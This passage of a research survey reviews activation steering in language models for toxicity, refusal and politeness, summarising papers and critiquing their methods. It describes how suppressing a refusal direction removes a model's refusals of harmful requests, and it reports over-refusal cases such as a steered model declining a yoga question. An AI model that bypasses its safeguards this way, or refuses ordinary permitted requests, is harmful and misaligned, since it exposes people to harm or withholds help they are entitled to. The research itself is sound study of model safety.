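They tested the gate on TET prompts in three models, steering each layer's attention output instead of the full residual stream. For each version, they reported the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. Each cell shows the result without steering, with CAA and with gated CAA.

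| Model | Toxicity (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5 / 13.7 / 8.6 | 13.65 / 14.27 / 14.16 | 60.8 / 60.0 / 59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5 / 4.5 / 3.5 | 14.81 / 15.52 / 14.78 | 53.1 / 51.8 / 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 / 14.2 / 9.8 | 10.66 / 11.12 / 11.02 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.0 |

The gate reduced toxicity further in every model, with about the same loss of quality. Gemma was the only model in which it also clearly preserved quality, returning perplexity to its unsteered level. The researchers chose the strengths by their scores on the test prompts, so the exact figures are probably slightly too favorable. But the gated version also did better across the full range of strengths.

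The researchers used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity, steering a model away from them and towards refusals. They then gave it the opening of an unrelated story about an old man in a forest with two sons. Plain CAA turned the story into a remark about computer code. With the gate, the model kept telling a story about an old man, even at twice the steering strength.

*GAPS* (2026) tested the gate independently on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3-1.7B. At equal toxicity, gated steering again had lower perplexity than ungated steering. A finer gate, which treats each number in the activation separately, did as well or better. On MMLU, however, all the methods performed about the same in Qwen, so the benefit depends on the model and the measure.

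*Right Token, Right Time* shows that steering away from toxicity raises perplexity less when fewer tokens are steered, and less still when those tokens are chosen well. For Gemma 2 2B following ordinary instructions, perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. Steering a random half of the tokens gave 30.2, while steering the half that most needed it gave 24.5.

Gated steering can only correct toxicity that the gate detects. If the gate learns to detect only swearing, the steering will leave a calmly worded racist claim almost unchanged. If the gate can't distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, its output stays near 0.5 for every token, which is equivalent to ungated steering at half strength.

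### One direction or one for each user

People disagree about what is offensive, but the methods so far have used one toxicity score for everyone. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 study in which raters who gave more racist answers on a questionnaire were less likely to label anti-Black language toxic and more likely to label African American English toxic. Averaging over many raters hides such disagreements.

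*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, tested whether steering could adapt to individual users. It used PRISM, a dataset in which people from varied backgrounds rated model replies and chose between them. Diaconescu first built one direction for everyone from 200 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, subtracting the average activation on the rejected replies from the average on the preferred ones, and applied it to layers 16 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B.

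The aim was to match the toxicity of the reply the user preferred, not to minimize toxicity. For each prompt, the error is the average gap between the Perspective scores of the generated and preferred replies for toxicity, profanity and identity attack. If a user preferred a blunt reply that scored 0.16, a generated reply that scored 0.05 would add to the error even though its score is lower.

On 100 prompts, the shared direction lowered the average error from 0.0215 to 0.0148 at strength 0.3 and to 0.0164 at strength 0.6, but only the reduction at 0.6 was statistically significant. Most of the gain came from sensitive or borderline prompts. At strength 0.3, the error fell by 52% on safe but sensitive topics and by 33% on borderline harmful ones, and hardly changed on harmless factual questions. These reductions are small in absolute terms, since the unsteered error was only about 2% of the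 scale.

Diaconescu argues that this pattern shows the direction captures people's values, because a general reduction in toxicity would have affected every category equally. But a general reduction could also have uneven effects, since a reply about comfortable shoes has almost no toxicity to remove. The thesis gives two examples where the shared direction changed the reply, and the toxicity score fell in both. In one, this brought the reply closer to what the user preferred. In the other, the user had said that assisted suicide should be illegal and preferred a reply that engaged with the claim, but steering made the model hedge, which more than doubled the error.

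For individual users, the thesis built four directions, for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats, and mixed them:

v_user = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄

One version set the weights from the Perspective scores of replies each user disliked. Another learned the weights from 26,762 choices made by PRISM participants. To compare the mixtures with the shared direction, Diaconescu checked how often steering raised the probability of the user's preferred reply more than that of the rejected one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

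| Direction | Favoured the preferred reply |
|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 54.3% |
| Mixed from disliked replies | 59.9% |
| Mixed from learned preferences | 55.3% |

With 197 test cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the differences between the three could be due to chance. The personal mixtures also didn't beat the shared direction's lowest toxicity error, although that comparison is rough because the shared direction was tested on fewer prompts. After correction for the number of settings tried, only the shared direction's improvement at strength 0.6 remained statistically significant. However, the mixtures kept perplexity low over a wider range of strengths, whereas the shared direction raised it from 7.7 to 48,581 at strength 2.

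The design also limits what personalisation could achieve, because the weights from disliked replies and the toxicity error both rely on Perspective scores. Such a system can learn that some users tolerate more of what Perspective scores as toxic, but it can't easily learn that a user is offended by a remark Perspective scores as harmless, or that a word Perspective flags is friendly in that user's community.

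### When a clean score hides a bad reply

The easiest way for a model to avoid a toxic reply is to write something with little content. The computer code that replaced the story about the old man would probably score very low for toxicity, as would a page of "thank you" repeated over and over.

Blandness is harder to detect than a change of subject. The hedged reply about assisted suicide was relevant and had a lower toxicity score, but it was further from what the user wanted. Prompting can cause similar problems. In *Right Token, Right Time*, adding a safety instruction to ordinary requests barely changed perplexity or repetition, yet two model judges preferred the resulting replies to the originals only 42% and 46% of the time. The replies had got worse in some way other than fluency, possibly by becoming more cautious.

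Some tasks also require words that toxicity classifiers flag. A summary of a court case about racist abuse may need to name the targeted group and quote the defendant. If steering removes both, the toxicity score improves but the summary becomes less accurate. Tests should therefore include prompts like this and check separately that the output keeps the necessary details.

In the opposite failure, the reply becomes more polite but stays hostile. A steered model might replace a slur with a courteous sentence claiming that the same people don't belong in the country. Many classifiers would give that sentence a low toxicity score, so people need to read some of the lowest-scoring replies as well as the highest-scoring ones.

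## Steering refusal

To refuse well, a model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and decline only the harmful ones. Depending on the contrast examples, a steering direction can capture the recognition of harm, the act of declining, or a mixture of both. It is easy to make a model refuse more often, but much harder to make it refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones.

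### Two contrasts

One way to compute a refusal direction is to compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. This requires no written replies, because safety training makes a chat model process the two differently before it starts to answer. The other way is to compare activations on refusing and complying answers to the same request, such as "Explain dark matter" followed by "Sorry I can't" or by "Sure! Let me". Using the same request cancels out its harmfulness, so the difference should mostly reflect refusal.

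Comparing harmful and harmless requests is more ambiguous. A chat model refuses most of the harmful ones and answers most of the harmless ones, so the average difference in activations can contain both the recognition of harm and the preparation of a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by examining activations at the last token of the request and at the last of the few formatting tokens that chat software adds after it. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first position, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the second.

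Adding a direction from either position made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction makes the model refuse without changing its judgement of harm.

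A reader of their online summary objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. This matters because a direction that simply promotes words of refusal would also produce "No", whether or not the model classed the request as harmful. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence that the harmfulness direction represents something about the request, since promoting words of refusal would have had the opposite effect.

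Refusal may also depend on different features in different models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3-7B. Refusal responded mainly to a single harm direction, while the model's moral judgements depended on a wider set of moral features. The directions for the two decisions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.10. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal seemed to depend on the wider moral features too, although that test was only a consistency check. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation of harmfulness and refusal as a weakness and fine-tunes models to couple the two directions.

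### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported the founding result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and found one direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

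Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally listed benefits such as flexibility and strength. With the direction added, it declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This false reason fits the idea that the contrast captures harmfulness as well as refusal, though one example can't establish that.

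Suppressing the same direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues take this as evidence that the safety training of open models is brittle. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that directions for other behaviours can also weaken refusal if they partly overlap with this one.

The refusal counts relied on matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", which is quick but would also count an incoherent reply that contained an apology. The yoga reply shows that at least some refusals were fluent, and later work that used models as judges found the same basic effect.

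### Refusing only chosen requests

A model that refuses to discuss yoga is useless, so protective steering needs a way to leave harmless requests alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used two vectors. A condition vector, c, helps detect the type of request, and a refusal vector, v, makes the model decline. In simplified form,

h′ = h + f(h)αv, where f(h) = 1 if |cos(h, c)| > θ, and 0 otherwise

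The vertical bars mean that the sign of the cosine similarity doesn't matter, and θ is a threshold. Suppose c is (0, 0, 1) and θ is 0.5. The activation (1, 2, 1) has a similarity of 0.41, so the program adds nothing. The activation (3, 1, 2) has a similarity of 0.53, so the program starts adding αv and continues for the rest of the reply. In layers where harmful requests have the lower similarity, the program reverses the comparison. A search over layers and thresholds finds the rule that best separates the training examples.

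The method uses both contrasts. For the condition vector, the researchers compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, covering 45 categories, with ordinary instructions. For the refusal vector, they combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 refusing and 100 complying openings, which gave 10,000 pairs. Both vectors are the first principal component of the centred activations rather than the difference in means.

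They tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to compute the vectors. The table shows the refusal rates for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful prompts: before / after | Harmless prompts: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% / 90.7% | 0.0% / 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% / 86.2% | 5.2% / 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 83.3% | 1.0% / 2.4% |

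For comparison, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which had extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without steering. Adding the refusal vector without the condition raised refusals on both kinds of prompt.

An operator could also combine conditions, for example to have a model refuse requests that match either hate speech or legal advice. Reversing a single condition makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which could suit a health assistant. Reversal also worked on types of request that the researchers had not used to build the condition, such as gambling and financial advice. It worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others. For example, hate speech was easier to separate from other topics than legal opinions were.

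The low refusal rates on harmless prompts are encouraging, but those prompts, typically questions like which two countries use the euro, were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. A condition vector that mostly detected violent words would pass this test and still block "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. Conditional steering therefore needs a separate test on harmless requests that look dangerous.

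*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the on/off rule with a learned matrix that computes a steering vector from each activation. Training pushes this vector towards zero on harmless prompts and towards the refusal direction on malicious ones. The method needs no separate threshold, but it still depends on the model's activations separating the two kinds of prompt.

### Reducing over-refusal

*OPIUM* (2026) tested refusal steering on 320 harmful requests and 318 prompts from FalseReject, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding an ordinary refusal vector cut the attack success rate from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless prompts that the model answered in full from 56.3% to 38.4%.

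OPIUM then optimised the vector for both goals. The model now answered 61.3% of the harmless prompts in full, more than without steering, but the attack success rate was 27.5%, a reduction of only 5 points compared with 18.4 before the optimisation. In Llama-3.1-8B, full answers rose only from 39.0% with the ordinary vector to 41.0% with the corrected one. Whether the corrected vector is better depends on how bad a harmful answer is relative to a needless refusal.

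Directions trained by gradient descent can improve the trade-off itself. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions to control refusal while changing replies to harmless requests as little as possible. They tested the directions on XSTest, which includes the Python question and other harmless prompts with alarming words. At any level of over-refusal, the trained directions made the models refuse more harmful requests than the difference in means did.

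Models can also over-refuse in retrieval-augmented generation, where a program finds documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The model may refuse a harmless question because one of the documents contains harmful text. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) built 2,970 test cases across six subject areas and fifteen mixes of harmful and harmless documents. Steering towards activations associated with safe, helpful answers substantially reduced over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-7B. The method assumes that a straight boundary separates safe answers from needless refusals, which might not hold when someone has written a document to deceive the model. It could also work less well on subjects missing from the examples.

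### Choosing a direction without matching phrases

Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions from different layers and token positions, partly by checking whether the model's output began like a typical refusal. This check can mistake an answer for a refusal, since "I can do that!" begins with the same word as many refusals. It can also miss a refusal that begins like an answer, such as "Here's why I cannot help."

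*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) chooses a direction by comparing activations instead of words. It first finds the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless requests produce the least similar activations. It then adds each candidate direction while the model processes harmless requests, and uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the average activations at those layers resemble the ones that harmful requests produce without steering. It adds a score for the opposite change and picks the candidate with the highest total. It excludes candidates that come from late layers or disturb the model's predictions on harmless requests too much.

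In eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the directions COSMIC chose generally steered about as well as those chosen by matching phrases, though sometimes worse. COSMIC's advantage is clearer when phrases give no information. Siu and colleagues tested this by instructing models to refuse everything, so that harmful and harmless requests got the same kind of reply. When the instruction was present only while COSMIC chose among the candidates, its choices hardly changed. With affine steering, it picked the same layers as it did without the instruction in every model tested.

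Computing the candidates under that instruction was riskier. Adding the resulting direction still made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 95% of harmless requests, but it made Qwen2.5-72B refuse only 1%, compared with 63% when the instruction affected only the choice of direction. COSMIC can therefore choose well without useful replies, but it can't make up for candidates computed from poor contrast examples. The researchers also measured these refusal rates by matching phrases, a weak method that COSMIC avoids when selecting a direction.

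The COSMIC paper then applied its method to five models with weak or missing refusals, including two that other developers had trained to comply with every request. Steering at strength 1 reduced harmful compliance by 10 to 20%, with little effect on harmless requests. Higher strengths had unpredictable effects. In one Gemma model, strengths of 2 and 3 led to more harmful answers than no steering.

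### The cost of using sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder provides candidate directions without labelled contrast pairs. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) identified the features active while Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refused a single request for instructions on making a weapon. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers raised the candidates' activations one at a time on 250 other prompts and chose the feature that increased refusals most consistently.

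They steered by holding this feature at a fixed value for every token, whatever value the model would have given it. The table compares steering at two values against no steering and against a system prompt asking the model to consider safety. The first two rows show refusal rates on WildGuard, which contains unsafe and safe prompts, some with misleading wording.

| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
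|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher value, the feature also cut the average success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation from 55.9% to 32.6%. The system prompt lowered it slightly further, to 29.4%, and had almost no effect on accuracy.

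The steered model lost accuracy because it gave more wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the benchmark questions, but on MMLU the model chose option C far too often. Steering with a feature for Western philosophy also reduced accuracy, in some cases by even more, and a conflict between safety and ability can't explain those losses. This suggests that the damage comes from forcing a single feature to a high value, not from refusal in particular.

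A preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. A better sparse-autoencoder method may still be possible. The autoencoder used for Phi-3 Mini was small and worked on the sixth layer, which the researchers chose because the autoencoder trained best there. They also raised the feature on every prompt, whereas a condition like the one in conditional steering could leave most harmless requests unsteered.

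### Does refusal have only one direction?

Showing that one direction controls refusal doesn't rule out others. To study how many directions are needed, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. Adding directions should improve control up to that number, after which control should level off. Strengthening the directions must produce the behaviour and weakening them must reduce it, without making the text incoherent.

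To get several directions, the researchers subtracted the activations within each contrast pair, clustered the differences, and used the average of each cluster as a direction. With a single cluster, this is the ordinary difference in means. Suppose four pairs give the differences (4, 0), (4, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 4). One cluster gives (2.5, 2.5), while two clusters give (4, 1) and (1, 4). The two directions can capture a difference between kinds of pair that is lost in the overall average. The researchers also tried principal component analysis and a related method that doesn't centre the data.

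One study compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 contrast pairs for each and up to five directions. For refusals triggered by safety training, the pairs contrasted harmful and harmless requests. One direction gave nearly all the control, and several ways of computing it worked about equally well.

The directions for general refusal came from contrasting refusing and agreeing answers to the same harmless question. Steering with even five of these directions failed. In Llama, adding up to three directions made the model more likely to refuse, but weakening them had little effect on refusals. In Qwen, weakening them changed the refusals but also damaged the text. The directions for safety refusals barely affected general refusals.

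Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a more complex structure, but their design allows other explanations. To produce general refusals, they told the model to refuse every request. Steering had to overcome that instruction, so its failure could reflect how models represent instructions as much as how they represent refusal. They also recorded activations at the end of each complete answer, long after the model had started to refuse. Lee and colleagues used the openings of answers, and their refusal vector worked well at producing refusals. Comparing the two positions on the same questions would help show whether the structure of refusal or the choice of token caused the difference in results.

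Wollschläger and colleagues searched for more directions by training instead of averaging. They looked for a cone, which contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ at least 0

where the vectors b are perpendicular. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where both numbers are positive. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Directions sampled from these cones controlled refusal, though the weakest ones became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

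Perpendicular directions could still act through the same mechanism, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one refusal direction also reduced another, perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore trained directions so that suppressing any one of them would not change another's cosine similarity to the activations at any layer. Several directions came close to meeting this stricter condition and still influenced refusal, although each new one was weaker. The researchers take this as evidence of several independent mechanisms, but acknowledge that they trained all the directions to produce the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct ones.

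Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, built 11 directions for different reasons for refusing, using requests that were unsafe, incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or inappropriate in some other way. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Adding any of them still had a similar effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

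The wording of the refusals differed more across directions than their frequency did. Some directions made the model cite a policy, while others made it ask for missing information or deflect the question. Some sparse autoencoder features were shared by many kinds of refusal, and others were specific to a style or subject. A developer who wants a support bot to ask for an order number instead of citing a safety policy should therefore choose contrast examples in which the reply asks for missing information.

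### What a refusal direction acts on

Cheng and colleagues examined how different directions can have the same effect. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they compared a difference-in-means direction with two trained directions. One came from training the model to predict refusing or complying replies, and the other from training it to prefer one reply over another. The cosine similarities between these directions were only 0.10 to 0.42.

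The researchers then traced the effect through the connections between the model's components. For each connection, they estimated how much the steered reply would change if that connection carried its unsteered value instead. Keeping about a tenth of the connections preserved roughly 85% of the effect, while a random set twice as large preserved less than 10%. The connections that mattered for one direction overlapped by about 90% or more with those for another, and each set also worked for the other directions. The directions therefore seem to act through mostly the same connections.

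They also measured the role of attention in these two models and Qwen 3 8B. Freezing the content that attention copies reduced the steering effect by 64% on average, compared with 8.8% for freezing which tokens it draws on. Translating the steering vector's contribution to individual attention parts into vocabulary tokens produced words such as "forbidding", "prohibition" and "safety". This worked even for a trained vector whose own nearest tokens were meaningless.

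Setting 85 to 96% of each vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, kept most of the effect. The important numbers overlapped across the three methods more than chance would predict. This helps explain the low cosine similarities, since two vectors can share the few numbers that matter and differ in the rest. However, all the directions were applied at the same layer, so directions applied elsewhere might use other connections.

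### Which results can hold together

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control safety refusals, and Wang and colleagues confirmed it in two models. Neither result rules out other effective directions. If one direction already makes nearly every reply a refusal, adding a second can't raise the rate much further, even if it acts through a different mechanism. The cones and the 11 directions are therefore compatible with a steering dimensionality of one, but they contradict the stronger claim that refusal has only one direction.

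It is harder to reconcile the evidence for a shared pathway with the evidence for independent mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues found that three quite different directions use nearly the same connections, while Wollschläger and colleagues found directions that barely affect one another. Both could be right, because Cheng and colleagues didn't test directions trained to be independent. Two directions could also leave each other's cosine similarities unchanged and still pass through the same components. Tracing the connections that the independent directions use would show whether they share a pathway.

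The results on refusals unrelated to safety partly conflict. Joad and colleagues found that weakening the safety direction left about 30 to 50% of refusals in place for incomplete or unsupported requests, which supports Wang and colleagues' finding that these refusals involve more than the safety direction. But Joad and colleagues also found that a single direction computed from all 11 categories affected refusals broadly, whereas the five general refusal directions that Wang and colleagues tested failed. The most likely reason is that the two studies tested different behaviours. Joad and colleagues used requests that a model might decline on its own, such as a question with missing details, while Wang and colleagues told the model to refuse questions it could easily answer.

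## Steering politeness

Researchers have studied steering for politeness much less than for toxicity or refusal. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call the task "scarcely explored" in *From Black Box to Controller*, one of the few papers with direct results. More of the evidence concerns formality, which overlaps with politeness but isn't the same, since a reply like "no worries, happy to help!" is kind but informal.

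### What the label covers

Linguists often divide politeness into two kinds, following a theory by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. Positive politeness affirms the other person, for example with a compliment or a show of interest ("I love how your talk opens"). Negative politeness makes a message less of an imposition, through hedging, indirectness or an apology ("Would you mind if I suggested a change?"). A direction built from examples of one kind may not produce the other.

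In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) compared how people and models give feedback on performances such as presentations. The models relied too heavily on negative politeness, even where people preferred to build rapport. When the goal was to be informative about a poor performance, people often chose "was bad", while models sometimes softened the verdict. In a separate test with free-form replies, human evaluators preferred the models' replies to other people's 66% of the time. A chat model may therefore hedge a lot before any steering, and readers may not mind.

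### How the Stanford corpus rates politeness

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) introduced the standard collection, the Stanford politeness corpus. It contains requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Raters in the US scored 10,957 of these requests, each two sentences long and ending in a question, by imagining that a co-worker had emailed them the request and moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite".

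Some people use the ends of a slider more than others, so the researchers rescaled each person's ratings:

z = (rating − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation

A rating of 80 from someone who averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20 becomes 1. The politeness score of a request is the average of five such numbers, so 0 is typical and a positive score indicates politeness. The table gives the average score of Wikipedia requests with certain features.

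| Feature | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 |
| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite." | 0.78 |
| "Please" inside a sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you" | 0.47 |
| Hedges | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can you" | 0.09 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
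| Direct opening | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 |

The raters agreed mainly about the most and least polite requests. All five chose the same side of the scale for 62% of the Wikipedia requests in the least polite quarter and 51% in the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters. It may therefore be hard to measure whether steering has turned a slightly curt reply into a neutral one.

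The corpus also covers only requests, whereas chatbots mostly give answers. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a classifier on Wikipedia requests. It sorted other Wikipedia requests into polite and impolite with 83.8% accuracy, but reached only 67.5% on Stack Exchange requests, where people reached 80.9%. It could be even less accurate on a chatbot's replies.

### When "please" stands in for tone

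A simpler classifier that only counted single words still got 79.8% of the Wikipedia requests right. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that favoring certain words can also make a model's writing seem polite. The method changes the logits of the possible next tokens rather than the activations. It first measures how much more common each token is in polite Wikipedia requests than in neutral and impolite ones. At every step, it takes the 100 most probable next tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half most typical of polite requests. The same procedure can target neutral or impolite text.

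GPT-4o judged whether each output was polite, neutral or impolite. In Llama 3.1 8B, outputs matched the target 77.2% of the time with this method and 56.7% with prompting. Perplexity was also higher with this method, at 25.9 compared with 18.6. Prompting was at a disadvantage because the researchers used the base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions. An and colleagues didn't test activation steering, so their results can't show how it compares.

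The tokens most typical of polite requests included "Thanks", "help" and "please". The list also included "map" and "maps", which are unrelated to politeness, and the impolite list included "revert", Wikipedia's term for undoing an edit. The judge's instructions listed greetings, gratitude and "please" as signs of politeness, so a model could score well just by inserting them.

An activation direction can pick up the same words. Suppose a user asks "Is my report ready to send?" and one invented contrast pair is:

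- **Courteous:** "Thank you for asking! Could you please check the total on page 2?"
- **Curt:** "No. The total on page 2 is wrong."

The replies differ in tone, but also in courtesy phrases and in content. Only the curt one says that the report isn't ready and that the total is wrong. If most pairs follow this pattern, the direction will partly represent thanking people and withholding bad news. A better pair is:

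- **Courteous:** "Not quite yet. The total on page 2 is wrong, and the last chart still needs a label."
- **Curt:** "No. The total on page 2 is wrong, and you forgot to label the last chart."

Both replies now give the same verdict and the same two problems at about the same length, and neither contains "please" or "thank you".

Courtesy phrases are part of ordinary politeness, so removing them from every pair would be too strict. A researcher can instead use phrases such as "please" equally often in the courteous and curt replies. A curt reply can easily include "please", as in "Please read your own report before you send it." To check the result, the researcher can block the steered model from generating common courtesy words and see whether readers still find its replies more polite than unsteered ones.

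### Polite and impolite steering in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues steered politeness in both directions using features from a sparse autoencoder rather than a difference in means. They ran the smallest GPT-2 model on polite and impolite texts and counted how often each feature was active at layer 6. They kept the features whose frequency differed most between the two sets, combined them according to their average activity, and added the result to the activations. The politeness data contained about 10,900 texts, three quarters for training and the rest for testing.

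In each test, the model continued the opening of a text, and another language model judged the continuation. The opening had the opposite tone to the target, so steering had to counteract the context. The researchers compared steering with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.

| Method | Impolite after polite openings | Polite after impolite openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.8% | 5.0% | Not reported |
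| Full fine-tuning | 8.1% | 19.4% | 15.9 |
| LoRA | 6.6% | 18.3% | 8.3 |
| Steering, strength 0.1 | 23.4% | 10.3% | 15.4 |
| Steering, strength 0.3 | 52.4% | 26.6% | 34.8 |

Making the text impolite was much easier than making it polite. At the lower strength, steering towards politeness did worse than either kind of fine-tuning. At the higher strength, it did better than both, but nearly three quarters of the continuations still weren't polite, and perplexity more than doubled. The test didn't measure relevance or compare the method with CAA or prompting. GPT-2 has no chat training, so a current chat model, which is polite by default, might respond quite differently.

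Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, computed difference-in-means directions for five traits, including politeness and formality, using 50 contrasting pairs for each. They compared each direction with the first principal component of the activations from the same pairs. For politeness, the cosine similarity was only 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.27 in Qwen2.5-3B, yet steering with either direction gave similar politeness scores. The scores differed by 0.09 standard deviations in Llama, which is under the paper's 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference, and by 0.25 in Qwen, which is slightly over it. They conclude that a steering vector's success doesn't show that it is the model's own direction for the trait.

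The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. It compares the two steered outputs with each other, not with unsteered text, so two vectors that had almost no effect would also look equivalent. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors gave similar scores even though they pointed in partly opposite directions (similarity −0.54). If both had worked strongly, they should have pushed sentiment in different directions.

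### Formality at a fixed strength

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B Instruct for formality rather than politeness. Each contrast prompt contained four examples with either formal or informal answers. The researchers computed a separate direction for each position in the reply by averaging across 30 pairs of prompts, then added these directions to the outputs of the attention heads.

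One test input was "Ask if they wanna go somewhere with you." The table shows the results of steering towards formality at a fixed strength. The perplexity figures are increases over a prompt with formal examples and no steering.

| Strength | Added perplexity | Start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | "I would be pleased to inquire" |
| 1 | 37 | "I would suggest that you approach the individuals in question" |
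| 2 | 55 | "It is inadvisable for an individual to make such a presumption" |
| 4 | 1,751 | "Upon having having having having" |

At strength 2, the reply was a reprimand instead of an offer to ask, so the direction affected more than style. The formality classifier labelled the broken text at strength 4 as formal. It also labelled a reply that began "Wanna go on a trip w me? Heck yeah!" as formal, so its scores need checking against the text.

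Mistral's replies were already formal by default, which left little for steering to add. Dynamic Activation Composition therefore sets the strength separately for each token. It computes the next-token probabilities without steering and with steering at strength 2, keeps only the most probable tokens, and sets

α = min(KL, 2)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. Once the reply is in the desired style, steering changes the predictions less, so the strength falls. In the tests shown for combined steering, this usually happened after the first few tokens.

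In the example above, the dynamic method raised perplexity by 20 to 22 points at three of its four settings, about as much as a fixed strength of 0.5, and by 55 points at the other. When Scalena and colleagues steered towards informality and another language at once, the dynamic method generally gave the best balance between the two targets and fluency. It avoids the worst oversteering, but it still has a setting to tune and needs extra runs of the model for every token.

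### Getting formality without matched pairs

Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, keep content fixed by running the same text through a model with and without a LoRA adapter. They train one adapter on formal text and another on informal text, using a contrastive objective that makes the model's representations of texts more similar when their styles match and less similar when they differ. For each text, they subtract the original model's activations from the adapted model's. They then reverse the sign of the informal differences and combine all the differences into one direction. Because each difference comes from a single text, the formal and informal texts can be about different subjects.

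GPT-4.1 rated answers to everyday questions from 1 to 10. The CAA version in this test averaged activations over all the generated tokens.

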